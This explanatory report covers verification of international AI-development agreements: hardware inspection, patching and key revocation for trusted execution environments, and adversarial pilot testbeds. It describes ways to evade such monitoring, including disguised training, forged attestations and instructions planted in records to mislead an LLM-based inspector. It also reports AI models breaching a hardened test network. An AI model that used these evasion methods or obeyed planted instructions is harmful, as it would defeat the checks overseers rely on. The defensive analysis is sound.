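Random selection can protect both sides before a device goes into service. Suppose A delivers 60 splitters for a site that needs 40. B picks 20 at random and cuts them open in its own laboratory, and the other 40 go into the racks. If A rigged six of the 60, B has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If A rigged only one, the chance is one in three. If B supplies the parts, A can sample them in the same way. This works best for simple optical components, because examiners can recognise alterations to them and a splitter has no memory in which to store secrets.

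The working draft proposes continuing this after installation. The system's optical parts would be easy to swap while it is running, so that inspectors could demand one without warning and send it to a laboratory. B would then have no time to replace an altered splitter with a clean one. Short-notice site visits, known in arms control as challenge inspections, work the same way. But A could also use them to enter places unrelated to the agreement, so the rules have to specify which rooms inspectors may enter and what they may bring.

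### How far access can replace technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that parties who lack mature technology can often make up for it with physical access. Their clearest example is locating a rival's chips. A chip could report its own location if its key were secure, but in 2024 they expected secure keys to take at least two more years, and the attacks of autumn 2025 suggest that keys still aren't secure. Inspectors can already do much of the same job by counting chips and checking a random sample against a registry, using cameras to detect removals between visits.

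Nuclear treaties offer some encouragement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited places far more sensitive than a data centre. Harack and colleagues point out that a person walking through a data centre sees mainly the layout, equipment and cables, which A needs to check anyway. The visits become more intrusive if B keeps military hardware in the same building, which Harack and colleagues advise against. Working out the details takes time, though. The inspection protocol for the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages, and work on the equipment for verifying the 1987 treaty began years before the signing.

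Inspections would take a lot of staff time. A site with 100,000 chips and eight chips per server has 12,500 servers. If a two-person team needed 15 minutes to check each server, one team would need about 390 eight-hour days to inspect them all, and 20 teams working five days a week would need about four weeks. The same 20 teams could check a random sample of 300 servers in about half a day. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend one full inspection at the start, followed by random checks, visits after repairs and occasional challenge inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into a small number of sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. This would require fewer guards and cameras, but inspectors would have just as many chips to count.

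Access is a weaker substitute when A wants to know what the chips are computing, because an inspector can't see that. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to B's code could help by giving A correctly labelled examples of B's work to train its classifiers on. This is much more intrusive than counting servers, so B may admit inspectors but refuse to show them its code. A would then have to rely on taps and reruns, and nobody has yet tested their cross-checks against a hostile state.

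## How is a verification system kept secure after it is installed?

A and B can test each other's taps and checking computers by attacking them before switching them on, but these tests cover only the attacks that their experts know at the time. Phones and laptops likewise need security updates because researchers keep finding flaws that were there from the start. Verification equipment that nobody updates therefore becomes easier to defeat as it ages, even if its seals stay intact.

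Researchers also find new attacks on security hardware after it is installed. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025), a guide to weaknesses in Intel's trusted execution environments, had reached version 1.4 by February 2025. The January 2023 revision added three attacks and a recommendation to switch off a feature that lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

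### Seven steps from flaw to repair

Under an agreement, a repair would go through seven steps. Software makers already follow most of them, but rivals could abuse every one.

| Step | What should happen | What a rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody finds the flaw | Keep it secret and use it |
| Private report | The finder tells those who can fix it | Exploit a flaw that the other side reports |
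| Fix | The maker writes a correction | Work slowly, or add a hidden function |
| Joint review | Experts from both sides examine the correction | Raise objections to gain time |
| Signing | The agreed parties approve it | Refuse to sign |
| Rollout | Owners install it | Install it last, or claim that some devices are missing |
| Fresh attestation | Each device reports its new version | Report the new version, then go back to the old one |

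Governments that find flaws in verification equipment have reason to keep them secret. US agencies already decide whether to disclose flaws in ordinary software through an official review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. If both parties to an agreement use the same equipment, secrecy is also risky for the party that found the flaw, because the other may discover it too.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Breaking it first doesn't pay as long as

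*W* × (1 − *D*) × *F* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning the AI race that follows, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *F* is the first mover's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%. If the first mover has an even chance of winning, the left side is about 0.68, so it does better to keep the agreement. If a secret flaw let it cheat for long enough to raise its chance to 80%, the result would be 1.08, and cheating would pay. These values are guesses, but they show why it matters how long a flaw stays secret.

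A way around the restrictions is more dangerous if the chips enforce the rules themselves. A state that had found one could train models freely while its rivals' chips still restricted them. If the chips only supply evidence, the rivals can respond as soon as they notice a violation. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable.

Honest reporting also creates a risk, because if A tells B about a flaw in equipment that both use, B can exploit it until it is fixed. The parties could agree that A must immediately say which evidence has become unreliable, such as signed statements from one chip model, but may share the details only with a small joint repair team. Both sides would rely on guards, cameras and extra samples until the flaw was fixed.

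Aarne and Petrie also propose bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, and rewards for intelligence agencies that break the production process in authorised tests. A bounty may persuade a freelance researcher to report a flaw, but it is small compared with what a state could gain from a secret way around the agreement. The parties should therefore assume that each side knows of some flaws it has not reported.

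### Repair by update or by replacement

For each device, designers have to decide whether anyone can change its program after installation. If they allow changes, engineers can repair a whole site overnight, but an attacker who takes control of the update process can install their own program. Ruling out changes removes this risk, but the parties then have to replace the device when somebody finds a flaw.

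*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes fixed circuits for the network taps and programmable computers for the sealed room. Before running a program, a small trusted computer could check that both A and B had signed it.

This division seems right because traffic that a tap misses can't be recovered, whereas the parties can fix a wrong verdict from the room by correcting its software and running the same records again. Fixed circuits can also be small enough to examine completely. The draft mentions TrustGuard, a research design that checks a processor's results before releasing them. The checking circuit in its prototype took only 3,543 lines of code to describe.

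A site with 100,000 chips and one tap for every 250 chips would have 400 taps. If a team with observers from both sides can swap one tap an hour, ten teams could replace them all in 40 hours. Designing a corrected tap, manufacturing it and cutting open a random sample to inspect could take months. The parties could save much of that time by storing spare taps of a different design under joint guard.

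Some security functions could go on parts that are easy to replace. Petrie and Aarne describe the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard for plug-in cards that manage servers. An operator can replace the card without replacing the server's main circuit board. But the card isn't on the main path for data, so an attacker might more easily feed it false readings.

### Signatures that rivals can accept

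Carmakers already send signed updates to large numbers of vehicles. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the secure chips that hold keys in cars, describes the usual arrangement. The carmaker's main key authorises other keys, which sign the firmware. Each update also carries a version number and a rollback counter so that the device can refuse older firmware. Anyone who steals a signing key can send a malicious update that every car will accept as genuine.

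Under an agreement, one company or state shouldn't hold that power alone. Petrie and colleagues say that control over a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. In a "*k* of *n*" scheme, *n* parties each hold a key, and the device accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. An attacker then has to steal *k* keys, but *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. With five parties, the choice looks like this:

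| Signatures required | Keys an attacker must steal | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each key had a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, an attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of stealing three of the five. But three allied states could approve an update that harms a fourth. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, which makes urgent repairs harder to approve.

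One solution is to give every update an expiry date. The first updates might last a month and later ones three months, after which the device locks unless it receives a new one. If the parties can't agree on a new update, a majority could extend the old one. Without this option, a state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign a new update and let everyone else's chips lock.

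A party could also abuse extensions by signing a restrictive new update with the others, then secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

Petrie and Aarne would require fewer signatures for small changes than for new firmware. The parties could combine this with expiry dates. For example, three of five signatures could approve an emergency repair for 30 days, and all five would be needed to keep it after that. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a repair.

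If devices refuse to install old versions, B can't attest to a new version and then restore a flawed one. But B could still delay its update until A has updated, leaving B with the only devices that still have the flaw. B might also say that some chips were lost in transit and can't report their version. An expiry date limits the delay if B can't stop the device's clock. If the agreement only provides for verification, A can instead stop accepting reports from the old version after an agreed date, and the chips keep running.

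### Checking what an update contains

The experts who review an update read its source code, but the device runs a translated version that people can't easily read. With a reproducible build, anyone who translates the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A and B can each build the update on their own computers and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file awaiting signature. If somebody added a hidden function after the review, the hashes won't match.

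This doesn't help if the hidden function is in the source code and looks like an innocent mistake. Reviewers also need to see the source code, which a chipmaker may consider a trade secret. Devices that only one side has to trust avoid some of this difficulty. In the sealed room, A could repair its own checking computer without persuading B that the new software has no hidden function, because B can still compare all of the computer's output before it leaves the room.

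Signed updates, protection against reinstalling old versions, and lists of revoked keys are standard practice in commercial products. Some open-source projects use reproducible builds. Joint signing by rival states and updates that lock AI chips when they expire are still proposals.

### Replacing the cryptography

Signatures and hashes can also become insecure. According to Ansari, Petrie's embedded off-switches would store the authoriser's public key in memory that can't be changed after manufacture. The off-switches would check licences with ECDSA, a common signature method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Fixing the key prevents an attacker from replacing it, but also prevents the parties from replacing it if somebody steals the matching secret key. As a compromise, the factory could store several public keys, each for a different signature method, with some kept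 in reserve.

Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers and note that advances in AI might bring these computers sooner. They cite work by the company zeroRISC on using these signatures in secure boot.

A broken hash function would be a more serious problem for stored evidence. B writes its own logs, so if it could find two files with the same hash, it could prepare a true log and a false, innocent-looking one, send A the hash they share, and later produce the false log. In *AI Verification*, a CSET paper, Mittelsteadt (2021) considers a break in the best hash functions extremely unlikely but advises governments to prepare for one. Earlier hash functions from reputable bodies have had serious flaws.

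The parties can protect old records if they replace the old hashes before anyone can forge data that matches them. B would bring the stored data into the sealed room, where both sides' computers would check the data against the old hashes and issue new hashes from a stronger function. Once the old function has failed, a match no longer proves that the records are genuine.

### How Intel restores trust after a flaw

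Intel has a regular procedure for restoring trust in its TEEs, called Trusted Computing Base Recovery. Intel starts a round when a flaw or another problem requires a change to the components that the TEE depends on. The round works roughly as follows:

1. Intel prepares signed corrections and publishes new reference data, which state which versions now count as secure. It also issues new certificates for the chips' attestation keys.
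2. Server makers put some of the corrections into their own updates.
3. The machine's owner installs them. Some take effect while the machine is running, but others need a full restart.
4. The machine signs a new report, and the party checking it compares the versions with the reference data.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of fixes between February 2024 and February 2026, covering 24 sets of flaws. Sixteen of those sets affected the main fourth-generation Xeon server processors. A verifier would therefore have to renew its trust in such a machine about every six months.

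Owners need time to install the corrections. Intel explains that many customers could lose access to services if machines became "out of date" as soon as a round began, so it allows a grace period. For the round it announced on 10 February 2026, the default reference data don't include the new requirements until 10 February 2027. A verifier can ask for the new data at once or choose a particular round.

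The grace period used to be much shorter. Fortanix, a security company, says valid versions of the reference data were once at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this gap to six months for a round in March 2024 and to 12 months for another that November. Until Intel made further changes, a verifier relying only on Intel's main certificate couldn't tell which valid version it had received, so B could have shown A old data that still approved a flawed machine.

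A one-year grace period suits a cloud company that wants to avoid interruptions, but it is much too long for A, because under a strict limit B could finish a forbidden training run within days. A should use the new data as soon as they are available. The agreement should state how long B has to install each correction, so that A can't use a new round of corrections to declare B's machines untrustworthy before B has had time to install them.

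The checking software also needs repairs. For some rounds, Intel's verification library could give an incomplete list of the known flaws affecting a machine, though it still reported correctly whether the machine was up to date. Intel identified the problem in a round from autumn 2024 and released a fix in late 2025.

### Leaked keys and hardware that nobody can patch

A software update may not help if an attacker has copied a secret key. After the TEE.fail attack, the researchers built an automated program that produced false statements with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded in November 2025 by updating its revocation list, which identifies the keys that verifiers should reject. The sample checking tool that came with the researchers' program used an old copy of the list, so it still accepted the false statements. A verifier should therefore fetch the current list for every check.

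Intel could revoke that key because it knew about the leak. If B steals a key, it won't tell anyone. A might notice statements from two machines signed with the same key, or learn of the theft from an informant, but until then the forged statements look genuine. Revocation could also be abused. If a company in A's country controls the revocation list, A could have the company revoke the keys of B's chips that haven't been tampered with, then accuse B of failing to verify them. The parties would need to approve revocations jointly and have a quick way to suspend a suspect key while they investigate.

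Revoking a key leaves an honest owner with a machine that nobody trusts. Elod asked on Intel's forum how an owner could recover, and whether a physical audit and a lock could help (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Together, these could show that the machine was intact and prevent further attacks, but they couldn't prove that no copy of the old key existed. The machine would need a new key that the attacker couldn't work out from the old one.

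A flaw may be impossible to fix, because nobody can change a processor's circuits or the fuses that hold its original secrets after manufacture. Intel's guidance also has a category, "No Planned Mitigation", for known problems that the company doesn't intend to fix. When a flaw can't or won't be fixed, the parties can turn off the affected feature, trust the chip's reports only while guards or cameras watch it, or ignore the reports and rely on network taps and reruns of the computation. If none of these gives enough assurance, they have to replace the chip or remove it from the declared site under supervision. Aarne and Petrie would send failed security devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

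### A flaw that stays secret for 200 days

In a hypothetical timeline, B finds a flaw on day 0 that lets it falsify some of the evidence from a declared site. An independent researcher finds the same flaw and makes it public on day 200. The parties agree on a repair and have installed it on every affected device by day 290.

Any evidence from those 290 days that depended on the flawed part is now in doubt. At the training speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 operations in that time, enough to reach even the loosest proposed limit. If B diverted only 1% of the chips, those chips could perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the strictest limit.

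A doesn't know when B found the flaw, so A's position is worse than the timeline suggests. If B installed the flawed version 400 days before day 0, A has to consider 690 days of records. B may have done nothing wrong, and would then need a way to show it.

What A can still find out depends on which part had the flaw, and on whether other evidence survives that the flaw couldn't affect.

| Flawed part | What B could have done | What A can check afterwards |
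|---|---|---|
| Attestation in the chips | Signed false statements about the software | Hashes from the taps, reruns of stored data, power readings |
| Computers in the sealed room | Obtained passes for forbidden work | The same records, rerun on repaired computers |
| Network taps | Kept some traffic out of the record | Power readings, camera footage, records from other taps |

The second case is the easiest to repair because A already has the hashes, so B can't replace the stored data with an innocent version. The third is the hardest because power readings can show that the chips were busy but leave much doubt about what they were computing. A should therefore keep its own copies of the readings, footage and hashes on equipment that doesn't share software with the site.

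Newer software can also catch forbidden work that the original check missed. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier that recognises such work and then running it on old usage logs. If B's disguise has a 50% chance of defeating today's software, and next year's version would catch 80% of the disguised jobs that got through, B's chance of escaping both checks is 10%. B can test its disguise only against software that already exists.

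A late discovery doesn't take away a model that B has already trained, but it does add to the risk of a penalty. It is possible only if B has kept the data. If B may delete records after 180 days, those from the first 110 days are gone by day 290. If each chip at such a site produced 2,000 tokens a second, and each token took 4 bytes to store, 290 days of answers would fill about 20,000 terabytes. That is roughly 1,000 large hard drives, or 2,000 with a second copy, which is affordable for a site of this size. Users' requests and other traffic would add to the total. The parties should base the storage period on how long a flaw might plausibly stay secret, and treat missing records as a failed check throughout that period.

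### Faster discovery with AI

AI systems are getting better at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. The working draft already assumes that the attackers are states using AI. If both sides have such tools, each will find flaws faster, but agreeing on a repair may take about as long as before.

Judging roughly from Intel's rounds, a site would have a publicly known flaw about half the time if there were one round every six months and each repair took 90 days to review, sign and install. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, the site would have one almost all the time. At that rate, cutting the repair time to 30 days would reduce this to about a third of the time. The parties would therefore need permanent review teams and a procedure for emergency signatures before the first serious flaw appeared.

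Publishing a repair also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI can speed up that comparison. Under an agreement, B's reviewers see the repair before A has installed it, so each extra day of rollout gives B more time to exploit the flaw.

Faster discovery also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of staying unknown to others for 200 days. If the others search twice as fast, that chance falls to 25%. B can look for more flaws to replace the ones it loses, but a small device with fixed circuits may have few left to find. Defenders should use the same AI tools before installation, when they can correct a design without asking a rival to approve an update. Large programs that change often will benefit less from this, because each new version can introduce new flaws.

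AI could also help check old records. Petrie and Aarne propose running a language model inside the site as an inspector that looks for disguised work, and updating it as models improve. According to the working draft, Hausenloy and Li built such an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It used power, memory and temperature readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. B could attack an inspector by hiding instructions to it in the records it reads. A and B would also have to agree on each new version of the inspector.

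### Keeping inspected code unchanged

Between updates, A needs to know that B hasn't altered the approved software. Mittelsteadt considers a similar problem for military drones and other machines, where the owner could change the code as soon as inspectors left. He quotes the US Defense Department, whose "anti-tamper" methods are meant to delay an attacker until a new generation replaces the protected technology. Such methods therefore depend on replacing the technology regularly.

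He discusses three methods in detail:

- **Hashing.** Inspectors record a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one at the next visit. A device could also send hashes between visits. But if B controls the device that computes the hash, it can send the old value after changing the code, so A needs a trusted way to read the code itself.
- **Obfuscation.** The owner scrambles the code so that it still works but people can't easily understand it. Inspectors can keep a copy and compare it later without learning how the program works. According to Mittelsteadt, the US defence research agency DARPA found that experts could defeat the best methods of the time in about a day.
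- **Monitoring emissions.** Computers give off weak electromagnetic radiation that varies with the code they run. A sensor can learn the normal pattern and report changes. In research funded by DARPA, a similar system detected added malware more than 99% of the time. Ageing circuits and nearby electrical equipment can also change the pattern.

All three methods would also flag an honest update. After each update, inspectors would have to record the new hash or copy the new code, and the emission sensor would have to learn a new pattern. As with the power monitors, A would have to control what the machine ran while the sensor was learning.

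### Recertification, costs and the final decision

A certificate applies only to the version that the testers examined. Retesting the whole system after each six-monthly round of corrections would leave little time for anything else. The parties could instead test each changed part and whatever depends on it, and repeat the full test once a year and after any major new kind of attack. They should take the test devices from sites already in use, because new units won't show the effects of wear, repairs or tampering.

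Aarne and Petrie also want security devices to record when they lose power, so that inspectors can ask for an explanation. Otherwise, B could switch off a device, tamper with it and return it to service. If a device misses its recertification date, A should stop relying on its evidence until somebody has tested the device. A delay that A caused shouldn't count against B.

Chipmakers currently decide how long to support their products. When regular updates end, Intel may offer further support for a fee. After the final support date, Intel no longer checks whether new flaws affect the product, and checks against its reference data no longer give a positive result. If B's chips came from a company in A's country, that company could make them unverifiable by ending support. An agreement would need to include a promise of support for as long as the declared chips remained in use, or give another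 organisation the right to take over that support.

Installing updates twice a year, with four hours of downtime each time, would take up only about 0.1% of the year's computing time. Expert reviews, spare devices and repeated tests would probably cost more than this downtime. If B had to pay for all of them, it would save money by delaying repairs. A shared fund would weaken that incentive, and it could pay for urgent work before the parties had settled who was responsible for the flaw.

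Each side still has to decide for itself whether to believe the evidence. In a review of Intel's TDX, Google says that cloud customers can have an outside service check attestations but "must ultimately own that decision". Similarly, A could accept a joint commission's test results and still conclude that a flaw had made B's evidence too weak. In that case, the agreement should let A demand more inspections before having to choose between accepting the evidence and accusing B of cheating.

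## What do pilot deployments test, and what have they shown?

Before A decides whether to believe the evidence from B's site, it would help to see the same equipment tested in an ordinary data centre while someone tries to fool it. Two companies are preparing such trials. Amodo, the hardware firm whose H200 was used in the current-probe experiments, is building a recomputation system. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to servers at a European research institute. Most of what is known about both pilots comes from the companies themselves, and a news search in early December 2026 found no test results from either.

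### What each kind of trial can establish

A laboratory demonstration tests one component under conditions that its builders choose. It can show that a method works and how long it takes. A pilot tests a whole system on chips that people are using, so it can also show how often honest work sets off an alarm and how much the checks slow that work down. It reveals little about cheating, because nobody is trying to cheat. In an attacked pilot, an independent team tries to defeat the installed system. The team may find an attack that works, or it may fail after spending a known amount of time and money.

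Suppose a network tap misses one packet in a million when traffic is heavy. A laboratory test with light traffic wouldn't reveal the fault, but a pilot might if somebody compared the tap's records with the server's. An attacker would look for a way to cause heavy traffic and send forbidden data while it lasted.

Software simulation is cheaper than any of these. *Fides*, an open-source program, simulates a chip that is declared to run only inference but also runs a training step. In its demonstration, each spot check has about a 46% chance of detecting the undeclared training, and ten checks together have a chance above 99.7%. Because the chip's activity is simulated, the program tests the sampling arithmetic and the code for signing records, but it can't show whether a real tap would capture the evidence.

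### A laboratory result on wiping memory

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports measurements from tests of one component, the proof of secure erasure, which fills all of a machine's memory with data that the verifier can check. Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a fast link, so the engineers had the machine generate the data itself from a short seed.

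This creates an opportunity for B. It could keep the seed, use the memory for something else and recalculate any value that A asked for. To prevent this, the method makes each value a hash of several earlier values, so that recalculating one takes a long chain of work. If *q* is the number of hashes that B can compute before A's deadline, and γ is the smallest number it needs to recalculate a value, the wipe is secure as long as

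*q* < γ

The main processor in Amodo's tests computed 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, *q* is 40,900, and the engineers set γ (unrelated to the γ in the power calculations) at 65,536. Because γ is only 1.6 times *q*, B could exceed it with a somewhat faster processor that A didn't know about. A shorter deadline would widen the margin, and Amodo considers one millisecond generous for a fast network.

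The security slows the process, because the machine has to calculate many values that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) in the simplest way would have taken 9.1 trillion hashes and 61 hours. Splitting the memory into small sections made it much faster. Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware would take 43 minutes without its drives and more than 24 hours with them. In testing, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 once its fast cache filled up.

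Both GB200 figures are extrapolations from other hardware. If they are right, a daily wipe would take 3% of the time of a tray without disks and would be impossible for a tray with them. Amodo is considering data centres that keep storage away from the trays. The post has been corrected, because its first version left out part of the security requirement and so gave the wrong wipe times. Nobody has yet reported testing the method against an attacker.

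### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo describes its larger pilot in one line, as network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. The taps would record what enters and leaves the servers, and DiFR would compare the recorded answers with those from a rerun, allowing for small rounding differences.

Unlike the original DiFR experiments, a pilot on a working rack could measure how often honest answers fail the comparison during months of ordinary service, as batch sizes change with demand, engineers update the software, and parts wear out. The rarer honest mismatches are, the narrower the tolerance A can insist on. The pilot could also show whether the taps miss traffic and how much work it takes to match their hashes with B's stored records.

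The choice of parts affects how far pilot results carry over to a treaty. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a blog post by nacicankaya, reports on a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people. The more technical participants were interested in small demonstrations that use off-the-shelf parts but still resemble treaty equipment. Builders could base a tap on a programmable network card, which makes experiments easier, or on an FPGA, which has better security properties. If a red team broke the network card version, the flaw might not exist in the FPGA version, and if a tap survived, that would prove little about a different device.

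Amodo has set no public acceptance targets for the rack and has not named an outside team to attack it. For now, the pilot tests only whether recomputation works. A would need a further trial to learn whether the rack withstands attacks by B.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more complete trial at an unnamed, government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid is adding its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The institute has agreed to let the equipment sit in the path of live workloads, so a fault could interrupt a user's computing job.

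The first version of the system has to support three claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the compute runs | An identity fixed in each server's hardware, with audits of its physical location |
| How it is used | A signed list of jobs, checked against power and network readings |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from the trusted execution environments in the processors and AI chips |

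A plug-in management card starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server its identity and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a traffic-limiting device monitor the connections and enforce restrictions on them. A separate computer in the cluster, the "Assurance Node", compares all these signals with the signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before it, so nobody can remove one undetected.

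The system commits to measurements of the traffic and never keeps a full copy. This protects users' data but leaves the monitoring equipment with nothing that A could rerun. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately and let red teams attack it in its partners' clusters.

Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute has authority over the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it beforehand. A builder who knew the plan could strengthen the parts under test and neglect the rest. The attacks include false attestations, faked power readings, hidden network routes, floods of traffic, side channels and physical tampering. The red team will also try to get in through the ports that engineers use for debugging and by replacing the memory chips that store firmware.

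The two sides agree on a publication protocol before testing starts, and the results are published whether or not the system holds. Without such a rule, a builder could run several trials and announce only the one that went well. The project lasts 18 months, so if it began around mid-2026, when Amodo described the testbed as already operating, it will end around the start of 2028.

The institute's double role makes the test more realistic, because its staff control the building, the power and the servers, as B would. But the institute is also Lucid's partner and may want the project to succeed. How convincing the final results are will depend partly on who carried out the attacks, how many days they had and whether anyone outside the partnership checked their work.

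### What the acceptance targets would prove

Lucid has set four targets:

- The estimate of computing work from power readings must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system must detect an unauthorised change in the location of the chips.
- It must detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- The builders must fix every flaw rated "high" or "critical" that the tests uncover.

Only the first target is numerical, an error of 10%. That is respectable for a first attempt, but at a site with 100,000 H100s it equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough to exceed the strictest proposed limit in about three days. The target also applies to benchmarks, which aren't designed to deceive the meter. Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity by choosing data that took less energy to process. Lucid's estimator could meet its target and still miss work hidden this way, unless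 the job list and network readings revealed it.

It is unclear what passing the location and traffic targets means unless they specify a detection rate, a time limit and a false-alarm rate. For example, a system that takes a month to notice a missing server detects the move, but too late to meet a strict time limit.

The fourth target is easiest to meet when the red team is weak, since a team that finds nothing leaves nothing to fix. The target also doesn't require anyone to attack the repaired version. Lucid can patch its own software, but it would be unable to fix flaws in Intel's processors, which only Intel can change. The claim about which model is loaded depends on TEEs, and Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid relies on Intel's TDX, from which the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys.

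A pilot should also measure harm to the host. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets two aims for a verification system. Any evasion should be very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and the equipment shouldn't make the monitored site less secure. Lucid's red team will look for side channels, but none of the four targets limits how much information the new equipment may leak.

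### How far the components have got

There is little independent evidence about either pilot. Nexithon's profile, from November 2026, reports that Lucid has about 15 staff and has raised $13 million, part of it for a dedicated verification cluster, but contains no measurements. *AViD Workshop 2026* is broader in scope. The workshop's organisers, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, considered it feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running and thought that companies would pay for it, which is encouraging for Lucid's third claim. They also said that many of the approaches at the workshop weren't ready to deploy at scale.

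Amodo has graded the field in more detail in a "Verification SitRep" (situation report), which covers 17 pieces of engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*. That plan, from the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could slow AI development and check each other. According to *Fides*, Amodo graded four pieces as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those grades add up to 18, not 17, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. *Fides* and Lucid Computing between them describe the status of 12 pieces.

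| Status | Pieces of engineering |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; ways to cope with inference that doesn't repeat exactly |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; devices that block side channels |
| Not started | New types of tap and limits on bandwidth; a full set of inference software that repeats exactly; reproducible network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |
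| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

None of the 12 is graded "on track". The work that has advanced is mostly on algorithms, which researchers can test on rented chips. Installation, guarding and hostile testing have fallen behind, and these determine whether B can defeat a sound algorithm by running a cable around the tap. The grade for software that repeats its results exactly seems harsh given Cankaya's finding that inference usually repeats to the last bit, but he tested particular models and programs, and a data centre would need all of its software to repeat exactly.

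Amodo works on many of these components, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the remaining work. Lucid agrees with the overall picture and hopes to take several components from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed" within its 18 months, which would be fast for a company of its size.

### How to read a red team's result

Suppose a red team makes 60 independent attempts to defeat a system and fails every time. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 straight failures would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The organisers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is

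1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n*. One success in 60 attempts would raise the limit from 5% to about 8%.

A team's attempts to defeat a mechanism are rarely independent. If the team tried six methods ten times each and every attempt failed, the ten failures of each method may have the same cause. The result is then closer to six failures than to 60, and with six failures the 95% upper confidence limit on the team's success rate is 39%. A published result should list the different methods as well as the number of attempts.

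The percentage also applies only to attackers like those in the test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network hardened against intruders. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Testing with only the older model would have made the network seem more secure than it was.

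As with chip enclosures, a state may also hold back its best attack methods, so A should have its own agencies attack the system in secret even if the test finds no weaknesses.

Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because they may depend on flaws in the test setup. In the Zero Energy test, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no security staff to respond, and the testers had switched off one of Windows' protections. The attack still showed what the models could do, but a better-run network might have stopped or noticed them. The report on a compute pilot should say whether the attackers got in through the verification design, an installation mistake or a shortcut that existed only in the test. A flaw in the design calls for a new design. An installation mistake may be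 more serious for A than it sounds, because installers will make mistakes at real sites too.

Once the team finds an attack that works, the average success rate of its earlier attempts hardly matters, because B can use that attack every time. If the attack succeeds nine times in ten, the system has a serious flaw, even if the team failed 200 times before finding it.

The organisers also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every minute will "catch" all 60 attacks. They need to mix the attacks with honest work, keep the timing secret from the people who read the alarms, and score missed attacks as well as false alarms.

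### Two nuclear trials

Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. They disagreed over how to measure the size of an explosion. Soviet experts preferred seismometers, which work at a distance, while the Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushed it.

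In August 1988, Soviet scientists took measurements at an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan. Two explosions were too few to settle which method was more accurate. The cable method was burdensome because it required drilling close to the bomb and having foreign staff stay at a secret site for a long time. The cable could also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the weapon, so the host needed equipment to block them.

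The trial nevertheless gave both governments experience working on each other's test sites. In 1990, they signed a new protocol that allowed both methods and set detailed rules for the equipment. The treaty entered into force that December.

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They swapped roles for a 2009 exercise in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts, British experts playing the inspectors, and a container of radioactive cobalt standing in for the warhead. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors practised visiting a sensitive site in Britain.

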